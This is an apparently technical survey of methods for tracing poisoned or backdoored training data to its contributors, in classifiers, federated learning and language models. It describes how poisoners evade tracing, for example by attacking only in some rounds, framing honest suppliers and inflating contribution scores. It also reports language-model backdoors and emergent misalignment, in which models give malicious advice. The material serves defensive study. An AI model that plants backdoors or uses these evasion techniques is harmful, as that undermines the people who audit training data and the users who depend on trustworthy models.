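| Subpopulation | 2% | 72.2 / 92.1 | 63.5 / 54.8 | 47.1 / 19.8 | 24.0 / 1.6 |
| Sleeper Agent | 1% | 35.3 / 79.4 | 26.1 / 47.2 | 16.0 / 23.1 | 0.2 / 9.4 |
| Witches' Brew | 1% | 50.0 / 25.0 | 18.8 / 8.3 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 |

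UTrace accused at most 0.1% of the innocent contributors in these tests, so its accusations were nearly always right. But except in the patch backdoor tests, it missed many of the guilty contributors, so a contributor it does not accuse may well have supplied poisoned data.

Larger groups may escape detection partly because the method compares contributors with each other. Suppose guilty contributors score 1 and innocent ones 0. If one contributor in ten is guilty, that contributor's score is 3 standard deviations above the average, but if four in ten are guilty, each of their scores is only 1.2 standard deviations above it. The ranking can still be informative when nobody passes the cut-off. With four contributors behind a Witches' Brew attack, UTrace flagged no one, yet a guilty contributor ranked first in every trial. An investigator could reasonably start with that contributor's data,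 but ranking first is a poor basis for an accusation because someone ranks first even when everyone is innocent.

The results also vary by type of data. In four backdoor attacks on a film-review classifier, UTrace found 34% to 85% of the guilty contributors when there were four, while unlearning found at most 5%. On malware, UTrace found only 33% of lone attackers when the trigger used randomly chosen file features, but all of them when it used features the model already relied on. The latter attack was clean-label, so clean-label poison is not always harder to trace.

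The contributors in these experiments were much more alike than real suppliers are. Rose and colleagues drew each contributor's mix of labels at random, using a setting that kept the mixes similar. On CIFAR-10, a label would typically make up between 7% and 13% of a contributor's data. No contributor resembled a supplier who photographs mostly speed-limit signs, so the low rate of false accusations may not hold for the city.

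### Camel's accuracy and cost

Camel unlearns one contributor's data at a time. It comes from a line of research on cryptographic audits, described by Lycklama (2022) in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, that aims to trace problems to the responsible party without exposing anyone's data. In the table, Camel appears to work well when one contributor holds all the poison. It was better than UTrace for Sleeper Agent throughout, but it loses more accuracy than UTrace when several contributors share the poison of a subpopulation attack.

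Both methods are very slow under encryption. For CIFAR-10, with protection against servers that might break the protocol, Camel took 2,734 hours (about 114 days) to prepare an unlearned model for each contributor, and UTrace took 1,372 hours (about 57 days) to prepare the compressed gradients. If the servers can be trusted to follow the protocol, preparation takes 696 hours with Camel and 374 with UTrace. After that, each trace is faster with Camel, which needs only one prediction per contributor. On a fast local network with the stronger protection, a trace took 27 seconds with Camel and a little over three minutes with UTrace, which has to calculate the failure's gradient at 50 checkpoints. Nearly all of this time comes from keeping the data secret, which the city would not need to do because it can see its own data.

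### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data never leaves the contributors, who are known as clients. Suppose 100 towns want to train a road-sign model together without sharing their photographs. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. A central server sends the current model, with parameters θ_t, to all the towns or a selection of them.
2. Each town i trains the model for a while on its own photographs and arrives at slightly different parameters.
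3. The town sends back the difference, called its update Δ_i.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to θ_t, multiplied by a step size α_t.

The server never receives the photographs, so it can't search them for white squares. A malicious town can also do more than a dishonest supplier. Besides training on poisoned photographs, it can alter the update itself, for example by multiplying it so that it counts for more in the average.

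Servers can try to prevent this by replacing the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates, such as the median. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these rules in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, with 20% of clients malicious. The median stopped one backdoor attack on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the same attack succeeded more often with the median (93%) than with the average (68%). A detector that looks for clients with inconsistent updates accused 54% of the honest clients in that test and missed 85% of the malicious ones. Honest clients had different data, so their updates also differed, which made the malicious clients hard to identify.

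### Two scores for each client

Jia and colleagues propose a traceback method, FLForensics, for attacks that get past such defences. The server saves the shared model and the clients' updates every few rounds. When someone reports a failure f, the server estimates how much each client's updates lowered the loss on the wrong answer:

s_i = −Σ_t α_t ∇L(f; θ_t) · Δ_i(t)

An update that points against the gradient adds to the score.

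A malicious town should have a high score, but an honest town with many speed-limit signs will too, because its updates make the model more likely to predict "speed limit" for any photograph. FLForensics separates the two with a second score, s′_i, which the server calculates in the same way for a neutral input, such as an image of random noise, also labeled "speed limit". The honest town's updates should lower the loss on this input too, but a backdoor should affect it much less because the input has no trigger.

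The server then applies this rule:

1. Rescale the two scores to comparable ranges and group the clients with a clustering program that does not need to know the number of groups.
2. Keep the groups whose average s is positive. These are the suspects.
3. Divide the sum of s′ over all the suspects by the sum of s. The result is the threshold.
4. Calculate the same ratio for each group and accuse the groups at or below the threshold.

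Suppose the suspects are two malicious towns, each with scores (4, 0.5), and two honest towns with many speed-limit signs, each with scores (3, 3). The threshold is (0.5 + 0.5 + 3 + 3) / (4 + 4 + 3 + 3) = 7/14, or 0.5. The server accuses the malicious group, whose ratio is 0.5/4 = 0.125, and clears the honest group, whose ratio is 3/3 = 1. If it had used s alone, it would have accused all four towns.

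However, this rule always accuses someone if there are any suspects. The threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. Suppose every town is honest and the suspects are two towns at (3, 3) and two at (4, 2). The threshold is 10/14, or about 0.71, and the server accuses the second pair because its ratio is 0.5.

The server must therefore first check whether the failure came from an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest treating it as an ordinary error if every group's ratio is between 0.2 and 5. This rule would clear the honest towns at (4, 2) and still catch the malicious towns at (4, 0.5). In a test on 50 failures of each kind, the check recognised 96% of the attacks and 98% of the ordinary errors. At that rate, a server that traced 1,000 ordinary errors would still make false accusations in about 20.

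### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove that a malicious client's score s is at least as high as that of an honest client with few examples of the target label, and that the malicious client's gap s′ − s is no larger than any honest client's. The proofs assume that every client takes part in every saved round, that the neutral input is a real example of the target label, and that the loss changes linearly over each update. To explain why honest clients with many examples of the target label also become suspects, Jia and colleagues further assume that these clients' updates favour that label more than other honest clients' updates do.

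The definition of an attack matters just as much. It requires that, in every saved round, a malicious client's update lowers the loss on the failing input at least as much as an honest client's, and lowers the loss on the neutral input no more than an honest client's. If the loss is linear, the two theorems follow almost immediately from this definition, so they guarantee little about an attacker who doesn't meet it. Jia and colleagues accept that their assumptions may fail in practice, and their main experiments violate one by using random noise as the neutral input.

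### How well FLForensics works

The experiments covered five datasets and three attacks, usually with 100 clients. FLForensics made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations. Each row of the table gives the range over the three attacks.

| Dataset | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused | Honest clients accused without the neutral input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0–10% | 0% | 11.3–12.5% |
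| Fashion items | 0% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 0% | 10–12.5% |
| Tweets | 0% | 0–3.8% | 10–12.5% |
| Fruit | 0–12.5% | 0–3.1% | 12.5–15.6% |

The neutral input clearly prevents many false accusations. But Jia and colleagues picked one failing input at random for each dataset, so the percentages of clients judged correctly give little evidence of how much the method's judgments would change with a different failing input.

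A malicious client can try to avoid detection by behaving honestly in most rounds. When malicious clients had a 20% chance of attacking in each round, FLForensics missed 35% of them, and the trigger still worked 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for attackers, since evading the method weakens the attack. But even a weakened attack may be dangerous for the towns if their model misreads one in five stop signs that carry the trigger.

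The method did worst when the backdoor itself almost never worked, as with a trigger of 2 × 2 pixels. In that case it flagged 12.5% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. It also fails on indiscriminate poisoning, because the failing input has no trigger to distinguish it from a neutral one.

The second score could also help the city, even though the city's data is in one place. That data is likely to be unbalanced, since some signs are much more common than others. Jia and colleagues treated each training example as a client and tested an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which some labels had far more images than others and 10% of the images carried a trigger. Poison Forensics, which had made almost no errors on the ordinary version, flagged 18.9% of the clean images, while FLForensics flagged 0.8%. At those rates, precision would be about 37% for Poison Forensics and 93%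 for FLForensics.

### Failures staged to frame someone

All these methods start from a reported failure, and the report could be dishonest. A rival of an honest supplier might falsely tell the city that the model misread an image, choosing one whose gradient matches the supplier's photographs. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report failures are honest, but recognise that a malicious person could try to incriminate a contributor.

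*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, an auditing system that protects against invented failures. Training produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to the exact data used to train it. Each time the model answers a query, the system adds the input and the answer to a receipt for the user. Anyone who later requests an audit must present this receipt, and the audit proceeds only if the data, the model and the prediction all match it. This check also stops a guilty contributor from submitting clean data in place of the poisoned data. If someone sabotages the audit, the other participants can identify who did it.

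A receipt proves that the model gave a certain answer to a certain input, but the rival could have crafted that input to frame the honest supplier. In an evasion attack, the rival would try small changes to a stop sign until the model misreads it and the honest supplier's photographs score highly. Jia and colleagues leave such crafted inputs to future work.

An attacker can also design the poison to frame someone else. The honest supplier whose camera prints a white date stamp would be an easy target, because the attacker could use the same stamp as a trigger, adding it to photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit". When the model later misclassifies a stamped stop sign, the honest supplier's stamped speed-limit signs might score nearly as highly as the poison. Retraining without the honest supplier's photographs would help to expose the trick, because the failure should persist as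 long as the attacker's photographs remain.

### Manipulated contribution scores

Some systems also score contributors by how much their data improves the model, often to decide how much to pay them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single participant can inflate its own score, so the city can't rely on a high score as evidence of good character.

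The attack mostly targeted Shapley values, which measure the average improvement a participant brings across different joining orders. The attacker adds a few computer-generated images to its own data and gives them labels that its data lacks. It adjusts the images in every round so that its update is of ordinary size and points in roughly the direction the shared model is already moving. In one CIFAR-10 test with ten participants, this raised the attacker from last place to second and its share of the credit from 5.5% to 16.8%. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the attacker started last every time and finished between second and seventh. A filter for unusual updates almost never caught the attacker.

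Gao and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as essentially unchanged, but it fell by 4.4 percentage points in one combination and rose by 7.1 in another. Where accuracy rose, some of the extra credit may have been deserved, since the images filled gaps in the data. The attack also shifted credit among the honest participants, and some lost a large share.

These scores serve a different purpose from UTrace and FLForensics, and the experiments do not show that a traceback can be fooled in the same way. They do show that a high contribution score is weak evidence of innocence and a low one is weak evidence of guilt. For example, a supplier who poisoned 250 of 50,000 photographs could still earn a high score, without manipulating it, if the other 49,750 were excellent.

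### Using a contributor's record

The city may have information about its suppliers that isn't in the gradients, such as whether anyone has verified their data and how reliable their past deliveries were. *ANML*, by Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), combines such information with gradients to set the weight of each training example. It also examines when pooling evidence by contributor helps.

In one experiment, 40% of the contributors to a dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits supplied wrong labels. When all the errors were obvious, weighting individual examples improved the model by 58%, and working at the level of contributors improved it by 74%. When all were subtle, the improvements were 17% and 88%. Judging contributors was thus 1.3 times as effective as weighting examples when the errors were obvious, and 5.3 times as effective when they were subtle. It isn't clear what the subtle errors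 were, because the description mentions swapping labels such as "cat" and "dog", which a dataset of digits doesn't have.

Pooling a contributor's scores helps because small differences add up. If bad examples score on average only 0.2 standard deviations higher than clean ones, a single score is almost useless, but a contributor with 1,000 examples, all bad, would have an average more than six standard errors too high. In the city's case, only 250 of the dishonest supplier's 50,000 photographs are bad, so its average would rise by 0.001 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the standard error. Pooling therefore works best against contributors whose data is mostly bad, and rare poison like the city's needs a method like UTrace's top k.

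Records have to be fairly accurate to be useful. In another test, Zahn and colleagues varied the correlation between a contributor's record and the true quality of its data. Compared with using gradients alone, multiplying the scores together reduced the model's error by 40% at a correlation of 0.7 but increased it by 31% at 0.3, with a break-even point of about 0.5. When attackers had faked good credentials, even a more cautious way of combining the scores increased the error by 14% on average. A further version avoids this loss by ignoring the records when they conflict with the gradients. All the records were simulated, so the experiments can't show whether real reputations are accurate enough.

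Even an accurate record is better suited to weighting data than to assigning blame. *ANML* suggests giving new contributors a low default reputation. This does them little harm if it only means that their examples count for less at first, but it would be unfair if it also made them look guiltier when someone else's poison causes a failure.

### When a score justifies an accusation

The city first needs to establish that poisoning caused the failure. Suppose a method flags a lone guilty supplier 99.8% of the time, as UTrace did for the patch backdoor, and flags 0.1% of innocent ones, the rate that UTrace's cut-off was meant to allow. If the city already knows that one of its twenty suppliers planted the backdoor, the probability that a flagged supplier is guilty is about 98%. If only one in 100 of the failures the city traces comes from poisoning, the probability is 33%. The method and its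 score are the same in both cases, so the city can't judge from the score alone how confident to be.

The city should also base its cut-off on its own suppliers' scores. Experimenters set theirs using ordinary errors and contributors who were much alike. The city could instead trace a few hundred of its own ordinary errors and see how highly each supplier scores. A supplier who works in snowy areas may score highly for every misread sign in snow. Several such scores are hardly stronger evidence than one, because they have the same innocent cause. Several failures with the same trigger likewise add little evidence, because they may all point to one supplier for the same mistaken reason.

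Even when the score is right, the supplier may have passed on the poison innocently, for example as a reseller or the victim of a break-in. Jia and colleagues count a genuine client that an attacker has taken over as malicious. This is sensible for excluding its updates, but it doesn't show that the client's owner meant any harm. Signed provenance records tie the poison to the delivery but can't show who put it there or whether the supplier knew.

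Someone therefore has to look at the supplier's highest-scoring photographs before the city names anyone. If they show stop signs with white squares, labeled "speed limit", the inspector has evidence of poisoning that a score alone could not provide. If they show ordinary speed-limit signs in snow, the city should not pursue the accusation. Clean-label poison is harder to confirm by eye, so in that case the city would have to rely more on retraining the model without the photographs.

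When organisations train a model together on private data, the secrecy that protects their patients or customers also prevents anyone from inspecting suspicious examples. Before training, they should agree on who may examine an accused member's data and under what conditions. Otherwise, an innocent hospital might be able to clear itself only by disclosing records that the law forbids it to share.

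The evidence the city needs depends on what it plans to do. A high score is enough for it to set a delivery aside and ask the supplier where the photographs came from, since an honest supplier loses little by answering. Before ending the contract, the city should also have records that tie the photographs to the supplier, and either visible tampering or a failure that disappears when the model is repeatedly retrained without those photographs. To publicly accuse the supplier of sabotage, it also needs evidence of intent, such as messages or payments, which no analysis of the model can provide.

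## Tracing language model behaviour to training data

Failures are harder to describe in a language model than in a classifier, because a language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and the same failure can take many forms. Suppose the city also wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions, and one of the firms supplying example conversations has slipped in some that recommend its own towing business. The chatbot might later praise the business, give out its phone number or leave out its competitors, in words that match none of the planted conversations.

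The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, …, y_n, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

If the model gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.34. An investigator can use the gradient of this loss in influence functions or TracIn, as with a classifier. But the loss averages over the whole response, so if the harmful part is only one word in 300, much of the gradient reflects grammar, tone and subject.

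Model size is another obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters has a gradient with 7 billion entries, which takes up 14 GB at two bytes per entry. Storing a gradient for each of a million training examples would take 14 million GB.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions, using a much smaller set of prompts and responses. To save computation, developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Poisoned data can enter at either stage, but most experiments on tracing it concern fine-tuning.

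### How little poison there may be

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant when they pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would need more poison. According to Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the work, 250 documents were enough at every size. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts their share of the dataset at 0.00016%. The backdoors were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour, so the figure of 250 may not apply to more complicated attacks.

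If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens come to 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. Even a detector that found every poisoned document would need a false positive rate of about one in a million for half of its flags to be correct.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports it in models that screen chatbot requests for dangerous content. In these models, about 32 poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. On a classifier dataset that Anthropic uses internally, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test inputs with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 with 128, with one training run for each amount.

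The same number of poisoned examples is harder to find in a larger dataset. Someone who read 100 random examples would have about a 33% chance of seeing at least one of the 32 poisoned ones in the smallest training set, but only a 9% chance in the largest. Bowers and colleagues were concerned with an insider who can edit the data, so the city's list of suspects should include its own staff as well as its suppliers.

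Poison from pretraining can also survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. At 0.1%, the backdoor remained after several stages of clean training, and a weak effect persisted with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data. The backdoor hardly showed until fine-tuning taught the model to hold a conversation. An investigator who compared the model before and after fine-tuning might therefore blame the fine-tuning data, even though it was clean.

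### RepT

One way to make tracing cheaper is to compare activations and their gradients instead of the gradients of billions of parameters. The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, called representation gradient tracing or RepT, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's hidden activations. This gradient shows how the activations would have to change to make a response more likely. It has only a few thousand entries per token. The city could apply RepT to a bad answer from its chatbot as follows:

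1. Run a small set of relevant examples through the model and measure how similar each layer's activations are to those of the layer before. Choose the layer where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no clear minimum.
2. For the failure and every training example, save that layer's activations a at the last token of the prompt. These summarise the prompt just before the model starts to answer.
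3. Save the gradient g with respect to the layer's activations at the first token of the response.
4. Join the two lists into one signature, h = (a, g).
5. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and the failure's.

For a training example with signature h and a failure with signature h′, the score is

cos(h, h′) = (a · a′ + g · g′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Suppose a and g have two entries each and the failure's signature is (1, 2, 0, 2). A poisoned conversation with the signature (2, 2, 0, 1) scores 8/9, or 0.89. A clean conversation with the signature (1, 2, 0, −2) has the same activations as the failure, but its gradient points the other way, so it scores 1/9, or 0.11. Activations alone would rank the clean conversation first. In tests, combining activations and gradients worked better than using either alone.

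RepT can also show which words in a suspected training example matter. It rescales the gradient at each token of the failing response to length 1 and sums the results. It then scores each token of the training response by taking the inner product of that token's rescaled gradient with this sum. In one experiment, a model had learned from false examples that the chemical symbol for silver is Na, and the scores highlighted "Na" in the training responses. However, the method scores only words in the response, so it would highlight the towing firm's name but not a trigger in the prompt.

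The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged over many failures.

| What the bad examples taught | Bad examples | RepT | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.591 |
| Na as the symbol for silver | 100 of 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.588 |
| Korea in place of Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.542 |

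A random ranking would score about 0.05 in the first row, so the best competing method, a gradient method called LESS, did little better than chance. Gradient methods perform poorly partly because they average over the tokens of a response, which tends to give short responses larger gradients. A ranking by inner product can then favour examples because they are short. RepT is also much faster. When the experimenters fine-tuned all the model's parameters, RepT took 26 minutes to trace the harmful answers and LESS took 140 hours.

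The backdoor test was easy in some ways. Poison made up 5% of the data, every poisoned prompt began with the same token, "TY", and the poisoned responses all had altered sentiment. An investigator who noticed "TY" in the failing prompts could have found the same 250 examples with a text search. The result doesn't show how well RepT would find 32 poisoned examples among 33,000, or poison whose trigger varies.

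Like other similarity scores, RepT's can't prove that an example caused the failure. The main experiments compared the rankings with the known labels but did not retrain the model without the top-ranked examples. The city could do this with fairly little computation, since fine-tuning on 5,000 examples takes far less than pretraining. Even then, it might miss clean data that strengthened the poison.

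### Gradients for a million examples

Gradient methods become practical on larger fine-tuning sets if the gradients take up much less space. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, do this with a method called SimpleLoRIF. A language model consists mostly of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of parameters. For one example, the gradient for such a matrix is a sum of products, one per token, each combining the layer's input with the gradient at its output. SimpleLoRIF shrinks both to 32 numbers with random projections, which turns the gradient into a 32 × 32 table, M. It then approximates the table by

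M ≈ u vᵀ

so it has to store only the 32 numbers in u and the 32 in v instead of 1,024. The inner product of two such tables is

(u · u′)(v · v′)

and the score for a pair of examples is the sum of this over the layers. For instance, if u = (1, 2), v = (3, 1), u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1), the inner product is 2 × 4 = 8. Writing out both tables and multiplying them entry by entry gives the same result.

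The method also saves time by calculating gradients only for the last four of the model's blocks, which are groups of layers. With a small model of 600 million parameters, it processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether the scores could trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on other subjects. Such failures are hard to trace because the bad advice looks nothing like the code that caused it. The data also contains no trigger and need not look overtly harmful.

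The test used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. For each example, Reddy and colleagues calculated the average similarity between its gradient and those of harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure set. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing insecure from secure code, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model used for the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
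|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The connection was clear in Mistral after training but weak in Qwen. The last figure is well below 0.5, so the scores usually ranked secure code as more suspicious. An investigator who used one model's answers to trace the behaviour of another could have accused mostly innocent contributors.

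Even 0.865 is low for identifying individual examples. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, finding half of the insecure code would mean also flagging about 6% of the secure code. In a dataset with 1% insecure code, about 8% of the flagged examples would be insecure. The scores are associated with the insecure set, but Reddy and colleagues did not retrain the models without the high-scoring code, so they did not show that the highest-scoring examples did the most damage.

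### Removing influential bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, retrained their models. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them about other subjects. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values. About 45% of the answers scored below 3, which the researchers counted as misaligned.

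To trace this behaviour, they had to combine many answers into one gradient. They collected ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the question's average score. For three answers with scores of 2, 8 and 8, the average is 6 and the weights are −4, 2 and 2. The weights add up to zero, so anything the answers have in common, such as being in English, largely cancels out, and the combined gradient mostly reflects the difference between good and bad answers.

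They then ranked the training examples by influence and removed a fifth of them. Each result below is an average over 12 training runs. WildGuard is a separate model that rates how harmful a text is.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, by WildGuard | About 45% |
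| Least harmful 20%, by WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores therefore identified examples that affected the model's behaviour, which ratings of how harmful the examples looked mostly failed to do. In a further test with half good and half bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores). Yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much; an obviously bad example can have little effect on the model.

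However, removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered misalignment by only five percentage points, because the remaining examples were all bad advice too. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. If five suppliers had each delivered a fifth of this data, the city could remove any one supplier's data and still have a misaligned chatbot. A low influence score would not show that a supplier's data was harmless either, since a model trained only on the least influential examples also became misaligned.

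The rankings also depend on the model. For automotive advice, scores from most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Even when the same model was retrained from a different random start, the correlation was only 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering generally worked best when Paulo and colleagues used scores from the model they were going to retrain. The city should therefore trace a failure using the model that produced it, and treat small differences in rank between individual examples as noise.

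### Tracing a trait

Much of a bad answer is unrelated to what makes it bad. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe an answer in which a model encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. When they grouped the most influential training data by subject, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms and tax relief.

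Their alternative traces a trait instead of a particular answer. It needs a vector v, a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, such as malice. If a(x) is the list of activations for an input x, the strength of the trait is v · a(x). Concept Influence uses the gradient of this number in place of the gradient of the loss on the bad answer:

I(z) = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The rest is the same as in an ordinary influence function, where z is a training example and H is the Hessian. For the revenge answer, the top groups were now about subjects such as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

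Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts that avoid parameter gradients. The projection difference compares the response y in the training data with the response y′ that the model already gives to the same prompt:

v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

The vector filter uses only v · a(x, y), without the model's own response. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the training response has activations (3, 1). The vector filter scores it 3. If the model's own response has activations (3, 2), the projection difference is 0, because the model already shows the trait just as strongly and has little more to learn. If its own response has activations (0, 1), the difference is 3.

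On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and Concept Influence 1,170 seconds, about the same as influence functions. Kowal and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy on four datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics, each with equal amounts of good and bad examples. They ranked the data with each method, removed different amounts of it and retrained the models.

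Concept Influence outperformed influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well when the bad training data resembled the behaviour in question, as with malicious opinions. They were less reliable on the mathematics set, where the bad examples contained wrong sums, and the vector filter sometimes failed to find the responsible data at all. The city could use the vector filter for a quick search, but if it found nothing, the data could still be bad.

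The choice of vector also determines what the method can find. A vector for malice might miss the towing conversations, which are friendly and helpful apart from the firm they recommend. One experiment avoided this problem by comparing a model before and after it acquired a backdoor and looking for new features. These features were good at ranking poisoned examples above clean ones, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, even though the search used no information about the trigger. The model had only 33 million parameters and wrote children's stories, so the approach may not work as well on larger models.

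### Filters that need no known failure

A developer can also use gradients and activations to filter fine-tuning data before the model misbehaves. The older filters don't transfer easily. A collection of conversations has no classes, so a filter can't measure how far an example lies from the others in its class. Reddy and colleagues make the same point about spectral signatures, activation clustering and Deep k-NN, which are designed to find poisoned examples that share a target label.

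Two newer filters, GraCeFul (2025) and GradSentry (2026), are for language models. GradSentry looks for unusual gradients using spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a signal is spread over its components. Reddy and colleagues say both filters are designed for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. The filters may therefore be of little use against emergent misalignment, which has neither, or against a chatbot that recommends a towing firm in many different ways.

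SimpleLoRIF can filter training data if the developer supplies examples of the behaviour to avoid. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset to filter Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, then fine-tuned four models on the rest. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests under a standard attack, which adds a specially chosen string to the request. The figures are averages over three training runs.

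| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The retraining and the random control are good evidence that the removed group made the models less safe, but not that each of its roughly 188,000 examples did. The group included simple programming tasks and even plain refusals of harmful requests, which may have matched the unsafe responses only in subject. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% made the 1-billion-parameter Llama about as easy to attack as no filtering, so the larger cut probably discarded examples that had helped make the model safer. As far as anyone knows, no attacker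 planted any of this data, and the city would be wrong to blame a contributor for supplying it.

Kowal and colleagues applied their vector filter to OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a model's score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well. Some of the improvement may come from training on less data, since the model scored lowest before any fine-tuning.

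### Audits without the training data

If the city bought its chatbot from a vendor, it might have no access to the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to look for poison by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The paper considers attacks triggered by a whole task. For example, a model might mention the same country in every poem it writes.

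The audit starts with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. Both models read the same text, and the program compares the probabilities they give to the next token. If these are p and q, and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

D is 0 if the models give identical probabilities. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.10. The program averages D over the prompts for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

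Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the audit next collects 90 responses from each model for each of the three tasks. It looks for any word that appears in neither the prompt nor the base model's responses, or any phrase containing such a word. If the fine-tuned model uses the same one in at least 60% of its responses, the audit reports poisoning and identifies the task and the word or phrase.

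Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of them and a wrong task for one. Many of the attacks had hardly worked. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, the audit identified the right task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, in which fine-tuning had introduced the harmless phrase "make sure".

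Narrowing the search to three tasks was important because the audit wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models when it checked all 141 tasks for repeated phrases. But the right task can easily be left off the shortlist if fine-tuning covered many others. The audit named the right task for eight of 12 poisoned models when the clean examples came from 20 tasks, but for at most two when they came from 40 or 100. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought this back to eight, but took about three times as much work. The list of tasks also has to include the one the attacker chose. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the audit classed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

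The audit identifies a task and some content, but not the responsible examples. If it showed that the chatbot keeps naming one towing firm in answers about parking, the vendor could search its fine-tuning data for that name and count the matches by supplier. Honest suppliers may have mentioned the firm too, so the vendor would still have to retrain without the suspicious conversations.

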